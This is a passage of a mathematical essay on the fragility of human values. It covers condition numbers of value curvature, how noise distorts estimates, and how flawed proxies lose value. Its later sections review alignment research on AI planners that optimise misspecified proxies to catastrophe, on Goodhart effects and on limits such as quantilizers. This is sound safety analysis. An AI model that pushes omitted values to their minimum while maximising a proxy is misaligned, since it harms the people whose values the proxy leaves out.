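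Structure can therefore make κ much worse than random draws do, so the random-matrix null is not an upper limit. Something similar could happen with values if many of the listed items mattered only through their overlapping effects on a few deeper ones, as blankets and thick curtains mattered only through warmth.

Two differences limit the analogy. First, the polynomial's huge κ depends on describing the curve by powers of t. With suitably scaled Legendre polynomials, which do not overlap as powers of t do, κ is 1 for the same set of curves. Second, people may care a little about each item on their list directly, whereas nobody wants a reaction rate for its own sake. If such direct concern added a curvature of 0.01 in every direction, κ for the ten-coefficient polynomial would fall from 1.6 × 10¹³ to about 176.

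### Ecosystems

Robert May's *Will a Large Complex System Be Stable?* (1972) applied random matrices to ecology. In his model, each of n species limits its own growth with strength 1, and a proportion C of pairs interact with random strengths of standard deviation s. For large n, the ecosystem returns to equilibrium after a small disturbance only if s√(nC) is below 1, so adding species, adding interactions or strengthening interactions makes it less stable.

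Real food webs differ from this null in ways that affect stability. A predator gains from its prey while the prey loses, so the two effects have opposite signs. Allesina and Tang (2012), in *Stability Criteria for Complex Ecosystems*, show that these opposite signs raise the limit from 1 to about 2.75 if interaction strengths follow a normal distribution. An ecosystem can then have more than seven times as many species, other things equal. Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues (2016), in *No Complexity–Stability Relationship in Empirical Ecosystems*, compared 116 food webs and found that May's three quantities did not predict stability. They attributed this to the link between predators' effects on prey and prey's effects on predators, and to the many weak interactions.

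A Hessian is symmetric, so the effect of sleep on the marginal value of exercise equals the effect of exercise on the marginal value of sleep. A value function therefore cannot benefit from paired effects with opposite signs. Because of this symmetry, U stays concave only while 2s√(nC) is below 1, which is a stricter condition than May's. Sparse interactions raise the limit on n, which at s = 0.05 is about 100 if all pairs interact and about 1,000 if only a tenth do.

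### Noise that looks like random preferences

Suppose a person has a hundred values, each with curvature 1, and no interactions between them, so that A is the identity and κ is 1. A researcher estimates every entry of A with an independent error of standard deviation 0.03. This is accurate by the standards of preference research, since the standard deviation is only 3% of each value's own curvature.

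The estimated matrix is then the identity plus 0.03 times a random symmetric matrix, which is the earlier model of diminishing returns with random interactions. The edges of that model's spectrum, 1 ± 2s√n, are 0.4 and 1.6 here. The researcher would report a κ of about 4 and a random-looking spectrum, although the true matrix is the identity. The apparent softest direction would be a meaningless mixture of all hundred values.

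Independent noise at this level also makes κ appear to grow with n:

| Number of values | True κ | Estimated κ | Estimated average multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 1 | 4 | 1.11 |
| 200 | 1 | 12 | 1.31 |
| 250 | 1 | 38 | 1.52 |
| 300 | 1 | undefined | undefined |

These figures use the large-n formula, and typical estimates of κ would be somewhat lower. At around 280 values, the smallest estimated eigenvalue becomes negative and the person appears to have no best point. A researcher who measured κ at several sizes of n, with the same accuracy per entry each time, would therefore find that κ grows with n even if its true value stayed at 1. The average multiplier is less sensitive to noise because it does not depend on the extreme eigenvalues alone.

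In general, estimation errors bias both ends of the spectrum even when they average zero. In that case, the estimated curvature along the direction with the lowest true curvature is right on average. But the smallest estimated eigenvalue is the lowest estimated curvature in any direction, so it cannot be higher than that estimate and is usually lower. It is therefore too small on average, and by the same argument the largest estimated eigenvalue is too large on average.

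Noise can hide real soft directions as well as create false ones. Suppose one direction has curvature 1 − θ and all the others have curvature 1. When n is large, its eigenvalue separates from the noise only if θ exceeds s√n, and it then appears at

1 − θ − ns²/θ

With s = 0.03 and n = 100, θ must exceed 0.3. A direction with curvature 0.8 disappears into the bulk, and one with curvature 0.01 appears to have a curvature of about −0.08. For soft directions, θ cannot exceed 1 if U has a maximum. With more than about 1,100 values, s√n is above 1, so even a perfectly flat direction cannot be distinguished from the bulk at this level of noise. θ has no such limit for stiff directions, so a stiff enough direction always stands out.

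Investors have the same difficulty because the least risky portfolio puts large weights on the directions with the smallest eigenvalues, which Laloux and colleagues point out are the most sensitive to noise. They suggest replacing all the eigenvalues in the noise band with a constant that keeps the total unchanged. In *Cleaning correlation matrices*, Bun, Bouchaud and Potters (2016) propose a more refined way to correct the eigenvalues. They caution that one of their corrections works for stocks but not for futures, where contracts on the same asset with different maturities are so strongly correlated that some true eigenvalues are very small. The two kinds of holiday are a similar case, and treating all small eigenvalues as noise would erase the soft direction that a planner most needs to know about.

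Avoiding the problem requires a lot of data. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the researcher varies two values at a time by one unit up or down, estimating their cross-partial to within 0.03 takes about 1,100 comparisons, or about 5.5 million for all 4,950 pairs. Doubling the step size would cut the total to about 340,000, but U might not be quadratic over that distance.

### Recoverable structure

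Some features of a large matrix can be measured even when none of its individual entries can. In *Robust Market Interventions*, Galeotti, Golub, Goyal, Talamàs and Tamuz study an online marketplace whose operator wants to choose taxes and subsidies that increase the total benefit to buyers and sellers. The operator needs the Slutsky matrix D, which describes how compensated demand responds to prices, but has only a noisy estimate with errors about as large as the entries.

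They decompose D into principal components (its eigenvectors), each representing a bundle of products. A subsidy in the direction of one bundle changes only that bundle's price and quantity. If the bundle's eigenvalue has size |λ|, each unit of subsidy raises the quantity by |λ|/(1 + |λ|) and lowers the price by 1/(1 + |λ|). The operator can therefore predict the effect of a subsidy if it can identify some bundles with large eigenvalues, even if it knows little about the rest of D.

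Demand has recoverable structure if it meets two requirements. First, D must have eigenvalues much larger than the largest eigenvalue of the noise, which grows as √n for independent errors. The Davis–Kahan theorem then guarantees that the leading eigenvectors of the noisy matrix lie almost entirely within the space of large-eigenvalue bundles. Second, a substantial part of what people currently buy must lie in that space. Otherwise, the operator might not know whether to tax or subsidise a bundle.

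Weak interactions can satisfy the first requirement if they all have the same sign. If every pair of products has an entry of −0.05, making them all mild complements, the leading eigenvalue is about 0.05n in size. At n = 10,000 that is about 500, while the largest eigenvalue of a noise matrix with independent errors of standard deviation 1 is only 200. Each interaction is a twentieth of the standard deviation of its error, but the interactions add up across millions of entries while the errors largely cancel.

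*Robust Market Interventions* illustrates this with 300 products in three blocks, where products are complements within a block and substitutes across blocks. When the block pattern dominates D, its two largest eigenvalues are about 130 and 80, the noise scale is about 17, and the leading eigenvector of the noisy matrix closely matches the true one. When irregular interactions make up 90 per cent of D, the pattern is still visible in the true matrix, but noise hides it in the noisy one. More than a third of the simulated interventions that base subsidies on the estimated eigenvector then reduce total surplus.

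In this model the marginal value of money is constant, so D = −A⁻¹, where A is the curvature matrix. A large eigenvalue of D corresponds to a soft direction of the value function that represents the whole market. The loss from a gradient error g also depends on A⁻¹, and equals −½gᵀDg. A planner who measures how choices respond to incentives can therefore estimate the loss directly, and has the best chance of finding the soft directions. Measuring curvature instead gives the best chance of finding the stiff directions, but the planner must then invert a noisy matrix to estimate the loss.

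Whether real demand has recoverable structure is unclear. *Robust Market Interventions* applies the condition to the characteristics-based demand model described earlier, using data on more than 3,000 products. The largest eigenvalue is about 2 and the noise scale is about 54, so the structure is not recoverable. The small eigenvalue also means that the value function has no very soft directions, but this result comes from the model's assumptions. Each characteristic adds to utility separately, so the direct relationship between any two products is substitution. Whatever the data, such a model cannot produce the widespread complementarity that would create a soft direction.

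The errors also need to be mostly unrelated. If one mistake affects all the estimated interactions, as when a survey question makes everything look more complementary than it is, the errors add up just as real structure does.

Estimating all of D also requires a lot of variation. Fuchs, Fukuda and Neuhann (2026), in *A Trilemma for Asset Demand Estimation*, show that estimating a full table of demand slopes for J assets requires at least J independent price changes, during which the way assets provide the payoffs investors want must stay fixed. They consider such stability implausible in financial markets, where news constantly changes what investors expect an asset to pay. A long study of one person's values has a similar problem if the person falls ill or changes jobs halfway through.

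### A test for one person

A useful test would start with ten or twenty values, because a hundred would take too many answers. Before collecting data, the researcher has to fix the list of values and the error metric, ideally one based on the mistakes of an actual planner. Everything not on the list should stay constant in every question. If participants imagine rearranging the rest of their lives in response, the researcher will be estimating a different matrix, generally one with less curvature.

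To measure the interaction between two values, the researcher varies both around the person's best point. One question compares an option where both values are high with one where the first is high and the second is low. A second question compares an option where both are low with one where the first is low and the second is high. The sum of the two score differences is, up to sign, four times the cross-partial multiplied by the square of the step size. Asking how much money would make the two options in each question equally good gives more information than asking which is better.

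The accuracy per entry must improve as the list grows, because the noise band widens with √n. Suppose own curvatures are 1, steps are two units long, and each answer has an error with a standard deviation of 0.5, equal to the loss from a one-unit step. The table shows how many answers would keep the noise band between 0.8 and 1.2 for a person with κ = 1.

| Values | Pairs | Answers per pair | Total answers |
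|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | about 4 | about 180 |
| 20 | 190 | about 8 | about 1,500 |
| 40 | 780 | about 16 | about 12,000 |

The total grows with the cube of n. Twenty values would be feasible for a committed participant, and forty probably would not.

The researcher should divide the questions into two sessions, each covering every pair, and estimate A separately from each. The first estimate supplies candidate soft and stiff directions, and the second measures the curvature along them. In the earlier example with 100 values and no interactions, the direction that appears softest in the first session has an estimated curvature of 0.4 there. In a second session with the same noise, the estimate would be about 1, with a standard error of 0.04. On average, the second estimate cannot fall below the true smallest eigenvalue, because no direction has a lower curvature than that. The two estimates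 therefore bracket the smallest eigenvalue on average, and the same method brackets the largest.

Repeats also give an estimate of the spread of the true eigenvalues without the noise. Errors add ns² to the average squared eigenvalue of one estimated matrix. If Â₁ and Â₂ are the estimates from the two sessions, tr(Â₁Â₂)/n doesn't include this extra term, because independent errors cancel on average. Errors that recur in both sessions would not cancel, so the wording and order of the questions should differ between sessions.

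The researcher can then compare the results with several models, after accounting for noise:

| Model | Interactions that recur in both sessions | Spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Separable utility | None | The own curvatures |
| Random interactions | Many, without a pattern | A band wider than the noise |
| Few effective dimensions | Many, explained by a few shared factors | A few large eigenvalues, the rest near zero |
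| Modular preferences | Mostly within groups | Clusters, with few eigenvalues outside the range of the groups |
| Sloppy values | Many, between overlapping values | Roughly even on a logarithmic scale |

A researcher can also create a null by shuffling, which keeps the own curvatures but moves the estimated interactions to randomly chosen pairs. This preserves the interactions' strengths but destroys their arrangement. For a person with ten of the independent ten-value modules described earlier, the eigenvalues are 0.7 and 3.7. After shuffling, the smallest is around −0.7 and U no longer has a maximum. A difference this large would be strong evidence against randomly placed interactions.

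Fitting each model to the first session and predicting answers in the second is a fair comparison, but ordinary questions mostly test the stiff directions. The second session should include steps in the directions where the models' predicted curvatures differ most. A model that predicts everyday choices well could still fail in those directions, and those failures matter most for a planner with gradient errors.

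To study how κ grows with the number of values, n, the researcher repeats the analysis on lists of five, ten and twenty values, adding values in random order so that the most important ones do not all come first. Adding values cannot lower κ, so only its rate of growth is informative, and only if the noise band has the same width at every n.

Even a careful extrapolation from short lists can miss weak complementarity between all values. The interactions of −0.01 that gave a κ of 101 at n = 100 give only 1.2 at n = 20. The researcher can check for this by asking the person to choose between the best point and an outcome that changes all hundred values by a tenth of a unit each. The person would choose the best point about 62 per cent of the time if utility were separable with curvature 1, but only about half the time with the weak complements. Detecting this difference at two standard errors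 would take about 67 comparisons, whereas measuring any one of the interactions to that accuracy would take about 40,000.

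## When a large condition number means a large loss

κ compares only the stiffest and softest directions, while the loss from a flawed proxy depends on where all its errors lie. A planner could know κ exactly and still have little idea how much value the proxy would lose.

### Accumulation and amplification

Suppose the gradient error in each dimension is an independent draw with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The expected loss is then ½σ² tr(A⁻¹), which we can write as

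½σ² × n × average multiplier

The factor n accounts for the accumulation of errors, since a longer list of values gives the planner more chances to make them. Only the average multiplier measures how much the curvature amplifies those errors. If A is the identity and σ is 0.1, the expected loss is 0.05 for ten dimensions, 0.5 for a hundred and 5 for a thousand, although κ is 1 in every case.

Losses that accumulate across dimensions do not necessarily make values more fragile. If each of the n dimensions adds the same amount to total value, the value at stake also grows in proportion to n, so the share lost stays the same. With logarithmic utility, even the total loss stays the same as categories are added. The weights aᵢ sum to 1 and category i has curvature 1/aᵢ in money units, so tr(A⁻¹), the sum of the weights, is also 1. A gradient error of 0.1 in every category means misjudging each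 weight by 10 per cent. The expected loss is then about 0.005, equivalent to wasting half a per cent of the budget.

To compare amplification between models, we have to hold the average curvature fixed, so it is 1 in every row of the next table. The last column gives the reciprocal of the smallest eigenvalue, which is the multiplier for an error in the softest direction.

| Curvature matrix | κ | Average multiplier | Worst multiplier |
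|---|---|---|---|
| Equal separable utility, any n | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent modules of ten, any number of modules | 5.3 | 1.31 | 1.43 |
| Mutual complements (−0.05), n = 20 | 21 | 1.9 | 20 |
| Wishart, m = 2n, large n | 34 | 2 | 11.7 |
| Mutual substitutes (0.05), n = 1,000 | 53.6 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Square Wishart, typical draw at n = 100 | about 135,000 | about 340 (no finite mean) | about 34,000 |

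κ is the worst multiplier times the largest curvature, so one very stiff direction can make it large without making gradient errors much costlier, as it does for the thousand mutual substitutes.

A small κ does guarantee little amplification. By the Kantorovich inequality, the average multiplier is at most (κ + 1)²/(4κ) when the average curvature is 1, which is about κ/4 for large κ. The two kinds of holiday reach this limit exactly. If we scale their two curvatures to average 1, κ is still 100 and the average multiplier is 25.5. Severe average amplification therefore requires a large κ, which can also occur with almost no amplification.

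### How planners learn determines their errors

Equal errors in every direction are only one possibility. Suppose a planner knows A and has to learn the person's best point from N comparisons, which the person answers according to the Bradley–Terry model. Each comparison is between two almost equally good options that differ by a step d. If D is the average of ddᵀ over all the comparisons, the standard large-sample formula gives the gradient errors a covariance of about

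(4/N) D⁻¹

The planner therefore makes its largest gradient errors along the trade-offs that the comparisons test least. The formula does not contain A, but the loss from those errors depends on A.

Suppose that 95 of a hundred dimensions have curvature 1, the other five have curvature 0.01, and the gradient errors in the stiff directions have a standard deviation of 0.1. If all hundred curvatures were 1, the expected loss would be 0.5.

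| Steps in soft directions, compared with stiff ones | Standard deviation of gradient errors in soft directions | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as long | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| The same length | 0.1 | 2.98 |
| A tenth as long | 1 | about 250 |

In the first row, soft directions add no more to the loss than ordinary ones. The errors have the form g = A^½ε, where ε has the same typical size in every direction. The loss is then ½εᵀA^½A⁻¹A^½ε = ½|ε|², which does not depend on κ. Complaints could produce the same pattern. If people object to any loss they notice, and the planner keeps correcting the proxy until nobody objects, the remaining errors will be smallest in the soft directions, where an error of a given size does the most damage.

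The last row describes a planner whose questions mostly concern obvious differences and seldom vary the subtle ones. The figure of 250 assumes the planner can move about 100 units in each soft direction. If it could move only 10 units in each, the total loss could not exceed about 3, because of the cap on losses in nearly flat directions.

Nobody seems to have measured which of these patterns real proxies follow. Eldagla and colleagues fitted reward models to two halves of a group of users, and the comparisons left many slopes undetermined. This is a worrying hint, but people might not mind what happens along those directions.

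### Leaving out a dimension

The dispute among alignment writers began with a different kind of error, the loss of a whole dimension of value. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that losing any one of several dimensions of human value would make the future worthless. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith collects his examples. Without boredom, a mind might replay one ideal experience forever. Without concern for contact with reality, people might end up in machines that simulate good lives. Without concern for consciousness, the future might contain flourishing that nobody experiences.

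When a proxy omits an attribute, its slope in that dimension is zero rather than slightly wrong, so the planner has no reason to stop taking resources away from that attribute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study this in a model where resources are limited, utility depends on several attributes and the proxy counts only some of them. Maximising the proxy pushes every omitted attribute to its lowest possible level, because any resources still spent on it could raise an attribute that the proxy counts. They also give necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy leads to arbitrarily low utility.

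Neth accepts that omitted features fall to their minimum but doubts that the result's conditions explain the harm. The result requires some omitted feature to have a low enough minimum. In the earlier two-feature example, each feature's minimum was zero, and a planner that started with two units of each and counted only x would raise the true total from 4 to about 4.25. The conditions also exclude every utility function that limits how bad things can get. Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every feasible outcome with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. Maximising the proxy must then eventually make things worse than doing nothing.

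Actual Balance concerns how essential a feature is, which curvature at the best point does not determine. For example, suppose two people each value n things equally, and the things have equal prices. One person's value function is the geometric mean of the n quantities, which is zero if any quantity is zero. The other person's is the sum of the quantities' square roots. Both functions have κ = 1 on the budget plane. In the table, the proxy has the right form but the wrong weights, and the loss is the share of the budget that a perfectly informed planner could waste with the same effect. In the first four rows, half the weights are too high and half too low by the stated percentage, and the result is the same for every even n.

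| Error in the proxy | Loss for the geometric mean | Loss for the sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent in every weight | 0.5% | 1% |
| 50 per cent in every weight | 13% | 20% |
| 90 per cent in every weight | 56% | 45% |
| 99 per cent in every weight | 86% | 49% |
| One dimension in a hundred omitted, the rest exact | 100% | 1% |

The geometric mean is the safer of the two for small errors, because it curves twice as strongly on the budget plane relative to its slopes, but it is far more fragile when something is omitted. Yudkowsky's claim therefore holds only if human values behave like the geometric mean in at least a few dimensions, so that no amount of anything else makes up for a complete absence. That is plausible for consciousness but much less so for, say, the taste of strawberries. A large κ is neither necessary nor sufficient for values to behave this way.

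### Are realistic errors like omissions?

As Carlsmith recounts, the researcher Katja Grace objected that Yudkowsky's examples are a very specific kind of "slightly different". Each deletes one component and keeps the rest intact. A proxy learned from millions of human judgments might instead contain moderate errors almost everywhere, as in the first two rows of the table. Those errors leave most of the value, and the share of the budget they waste does not rise with n.

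Yudkowsky has also made the broader claim, quoted by Carlsmith, that if someone began to mutate an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, the value of the resulting world would fall off rapidly. Whether it would depends largely on what a mutation does. Changing one byte of a computer program can delete a term or reverse a sign, which can be a huge gradient error. If the bytes instead store weights, many edits would change a weight by only a fraction of a per cent. The two sides are partly measuring error differently, so it would help to know which kinds of error a particular training process tends to produce.

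Carlsmith considers "extremal Goodhart" the closest thing to a formal argument for fragility. The name comes from the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that measures fail when they become targets. A proxy may track true value well among familiar outcomes, but extreme optimisation searches a far larger space, where the correlation can break down. The outcome with the highest proxy score would then be no better than a random one. Carlsmith adds that the argument needs a better account of when and why the correlation breaks down.

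The loss can depend on how often very large errors occur. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* considers a proxy score that is the sum of true value and an error. If the error has a thin-tailed distribution, such as the normal, extreme errors are so rare that the best-scoring outcomes combine a fairly large error with fairly high value. For example, if value and error are independent standard normal draws, an outcome with a proxy score of 10 has an expected true value of 5. Harder selection then raises expected true value half as fast as the proxy score. If very large errors are much more common than very large values, the top scores will mostly reflect errors.

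Carlsmith also applies the fragility argument to people. If any slight difference between value functions were fatal under strong optimisation, most people's ideal worlds would be nearly worthless to one another. The table suggests that only some differences are fatal. Two people with geometric-mean values whose weights differ by 50 per cent would each find the other's ideal world about as good as their own ideal world built with 13 per cent fewer resources. But Carlsmith has friends who would accept endless repetition of an optimal experience, and those friends' ideal world could be worth nothing to someone who considers variety essential.

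### Proxies that are close everywhere

A short argument seems to refute fragility altogether. Suppose that the proxy V is within ε of U for every possible outcome. Let x* be the best outcome and x̂ the one the planner picks. Then

U(x̂) ≥ V(x̂) − ε ≥ V(x*) − ε ≥ U(x*) − 2ε

The middle step holds because x̂ has the highest proxy score. The loss is therefore at most 2ε, whatever n and κ are.

This is consistent with the finding that soft directions amplify gradient errors. With a constant gradient error g, the proxy overrates the chosen outcome relative to the best one by g·δ = gᵀA⁻¹g, which is twice the loss. In the example with curvatures 1 and 0.01, a gradient error of 0.1 produces an overrating of only 0.01 in the stiff direction, because the planner soon stops, but an overrating of 1 in the soft direction. A small error in slope can become a large error in score if the planner travels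 far enough. This cannot happen if the proxy is within ε everywhere, because the gradient error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is then at most √(2ελ). This limit shrinks in soft directions in the same way as A^½ε does.

The usual reply is that real proxies are not close everywhere. People build them from familiar cases, and a powerful planner may choose an outcome unlike any of those. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves results about proxies that pass an idealised alignment test before an AI system optimises the world. The paper calls a proxy catastrophic if unlimited optimisation of it drives expected human value to its minimum, whatever optimisation method the system uses.

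One of Cross and colleagues' tests requires the proxy to be within a tolerance α of human value except on a small share β of outcomes. Outcomes are points in an n-dimensional cube, and both functions are continuous and run from 0 to 1. For every positive α and β, some catastrophic proxy passes this test. Cross and colleagues construct one by adding a spike to the true value function at its worst point, narrow enough to stay within the share β.

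The number of dimensions also matters, independently of κ. In a hundred dimensions, a region that spans half the range of every dimension fills only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the cube, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. If a proxy were badly wrong throughout that region, random tests would almost certainly miss the error, but a planner searching for the highest score might choose a point there.

Cross and colleagues also consider a finite world in which the proxy may disagree with human value on at most a share β of outcomes. If people regard no outcome as perfect, a test that permits even one disagreement will pass some catastrophic proxy, though many other inexact proxies that pass are not catastrophic. In their example, a system controls two railway switches, and its proxy agrees with people about three of the four settings but gives the highest score to the one that makes two trains collide. If some outcomes are perfect,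 and people distinguish at least three levels of value, a catastrophic proxy has to be wrong about all the perfect outcomes and at least one other, so when a quarter of outcomes are perfect, it must be wrong about more than a quarter of all outcomes. Large regions where people are equally satisfied therefore protect against catastrophic proxies, much as exactly flat directions did.

Their third test returns to the difference between omissions and wrong weights. The proxy must rise with every attribute that people value, but it can trade them off at any rate. When the feasible combinations of attributes are bounded, optimising some such proxy leads to the point that people value least on the Pareto frontier (the outcomes where no attribute can rise without another falling). For example, a restaurant that values both meals served and customer satisfaction could sacrifice satisfaction completely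 to serve more meals. A proxy can therefore be unsafe even if it counts every attribute. But the theorem allows the trade-offs to be arbitrarily wrong, so it corresponds to the 99 per cent row of the earlier table and beyond.

All these results concern whether catastrophic proxies exist. Cross and colleagues say that the spiked proxy is not very natural and that their theorems do not show how likely training is to produce one. Assuming that simpler functions are more likely would not settle this probability, because the choice of language for measuring simplicity can make any given function's probability arbitrarily large or small.

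In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a lower bound on the information a safe proxy must contain. In their model, random behaviour is harmless, but a highly capable agent causes catastrophe by optimising the wrong thing. The bound is inversely proportional to the chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The designer cannot just name one good outcome in advance, because it will probably be unattainable, so the proxy has to rank a vast number of alternatives. If value must average 0.5 on their scale, optimising an unrelated objective yields about 0.01, and no outcome is attainable with a probability above one in a billion, then the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits of information about human values.

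This bound assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the values of its neighbours. With a smooth value function, it does help. If U were exactly quadratic in a hundred dimensions, 5,150 numbers would determine its ranking of all outcomes. Marklund and colleagues allow outcomes to share a value within groups, but the groups remain independent. Their result is therefore most convincing for outcomes so unfamiliar that existing judgments don't help evaluate them, which is also where a quadratic approximation is least reliable.

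### Diminishing returns in the proxy

Optimizing a proxy that includes every dimension can still lead to extremes if the proxy leaves out diminishing returns. Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, imagines a robot that is unsure which of two reward functions is correct. One rewards each turn spent on a left-hand square, and the other rewards each turn spent on a right-hand square. If the robot assigns the first a slightly higher probability, its best policy is to go left and stay there forever. With even mildly diminishing returns, its best policy is to keep visiting both squares.

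The linear proxy has no curvature, so even the smallest difference in slope makes the planner spend everything on one good. This does no harm if the true values are linear too. For example, if two goods are equally valuable and have the same price, spending everything on one of them loses nothing. But if true value is the geometric mean of the two quantities, it falls to zero. Armstrong suggests that people fear extreme outcomes because they know their own values have diminishing returns, while the models they analyse often do not.

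He draws the same contrast between stiff and soft trade-offs using the Pareto frontier between the candidate reward functions. If the frontier is rounded, a compromise gives each reward function something and small errors have small effects, but if it is flat, small errors can push the outcome to one end of the frontier.

Armstrong concludes that there is no need to fear these effects unduly if the planner averages over many candidate value functions, puts them on a common scale and includes any diminishing returns. The ideal function must also be among the candidates, and its probability must not be unfairly penalised. For example, suppose a person's value is the geometric mean of a hundred quantities, or equivalently the average of their logarithms, and a planner is certain about 99 of them but gives only a 1 per cent chance that the last one matters. Averaging over the logarithmic functions,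 the planner spends about 0.01 per cent of the budget on the last quantity instead of the ideal 1 per cent. This is as bad as losing about 3.5 per cent of the budget, whereas leaving the quantity out would reduce the person's value to zero.

This works only for values that someone thought to include among the candidates. Armstrong thinks the hardest condition to ensure is that the ideal function is not unusually penalized, because any preference for simple functions will penalize it if human values are complex.

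### Limiting the optimisation

The other way to reduce the damage is to optimise less. Cross and colleagues suggest designs such as quantilizers, which choose at random from the top fraction of available actions instead of always taking the best-scoring one. Marklund and colleagues analyse an agent that is penalised for departing from harmless default behaviour. They prove that if some default policies turn out better than others, then some proxy and penalty strength will make the agent do better than the default, however little information the designer can supply. They call this Goldilocks' Law, because too little optimisation achieves nothing and too much causes a catastrophe.

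The example with curvatures 1 and 0.01 behaves the same way. Suppose the planner starts one unit from the best point in each direction, and a gradient error of 0.1 pushes it away from that point in both. It maximises the proxy minus ½μ times the squared distance from its starting point. In a direction with curvature λ, it stops (0.1 + μ)/(λ + μ) units from the best point.

| Penalty μ | Loss in the stiff direction | Loss in the soft direction | Total loss |
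|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full optimisation) | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.505 |
| 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.151 | 0.157 |
| 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.033 |
| 1 | 0.151 | 0.006 | 0.157 |
| No movement at all | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.505 |

Full optimisation here is no better than doing nothing, because the planner gains in the stiff direction exactly what it loses in the soft one. A moderate penalty avoids about 93 per cent of the loss because it stops the planner from drifting far along the soft direction while still allowing most of the useful correction in the stiff one.

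The penalty helps because the curvature is uneven. If both curvatures were 1, full optimisation would lose only 0.01, and a penalty of 0.1 would raise the loss to 0.033.
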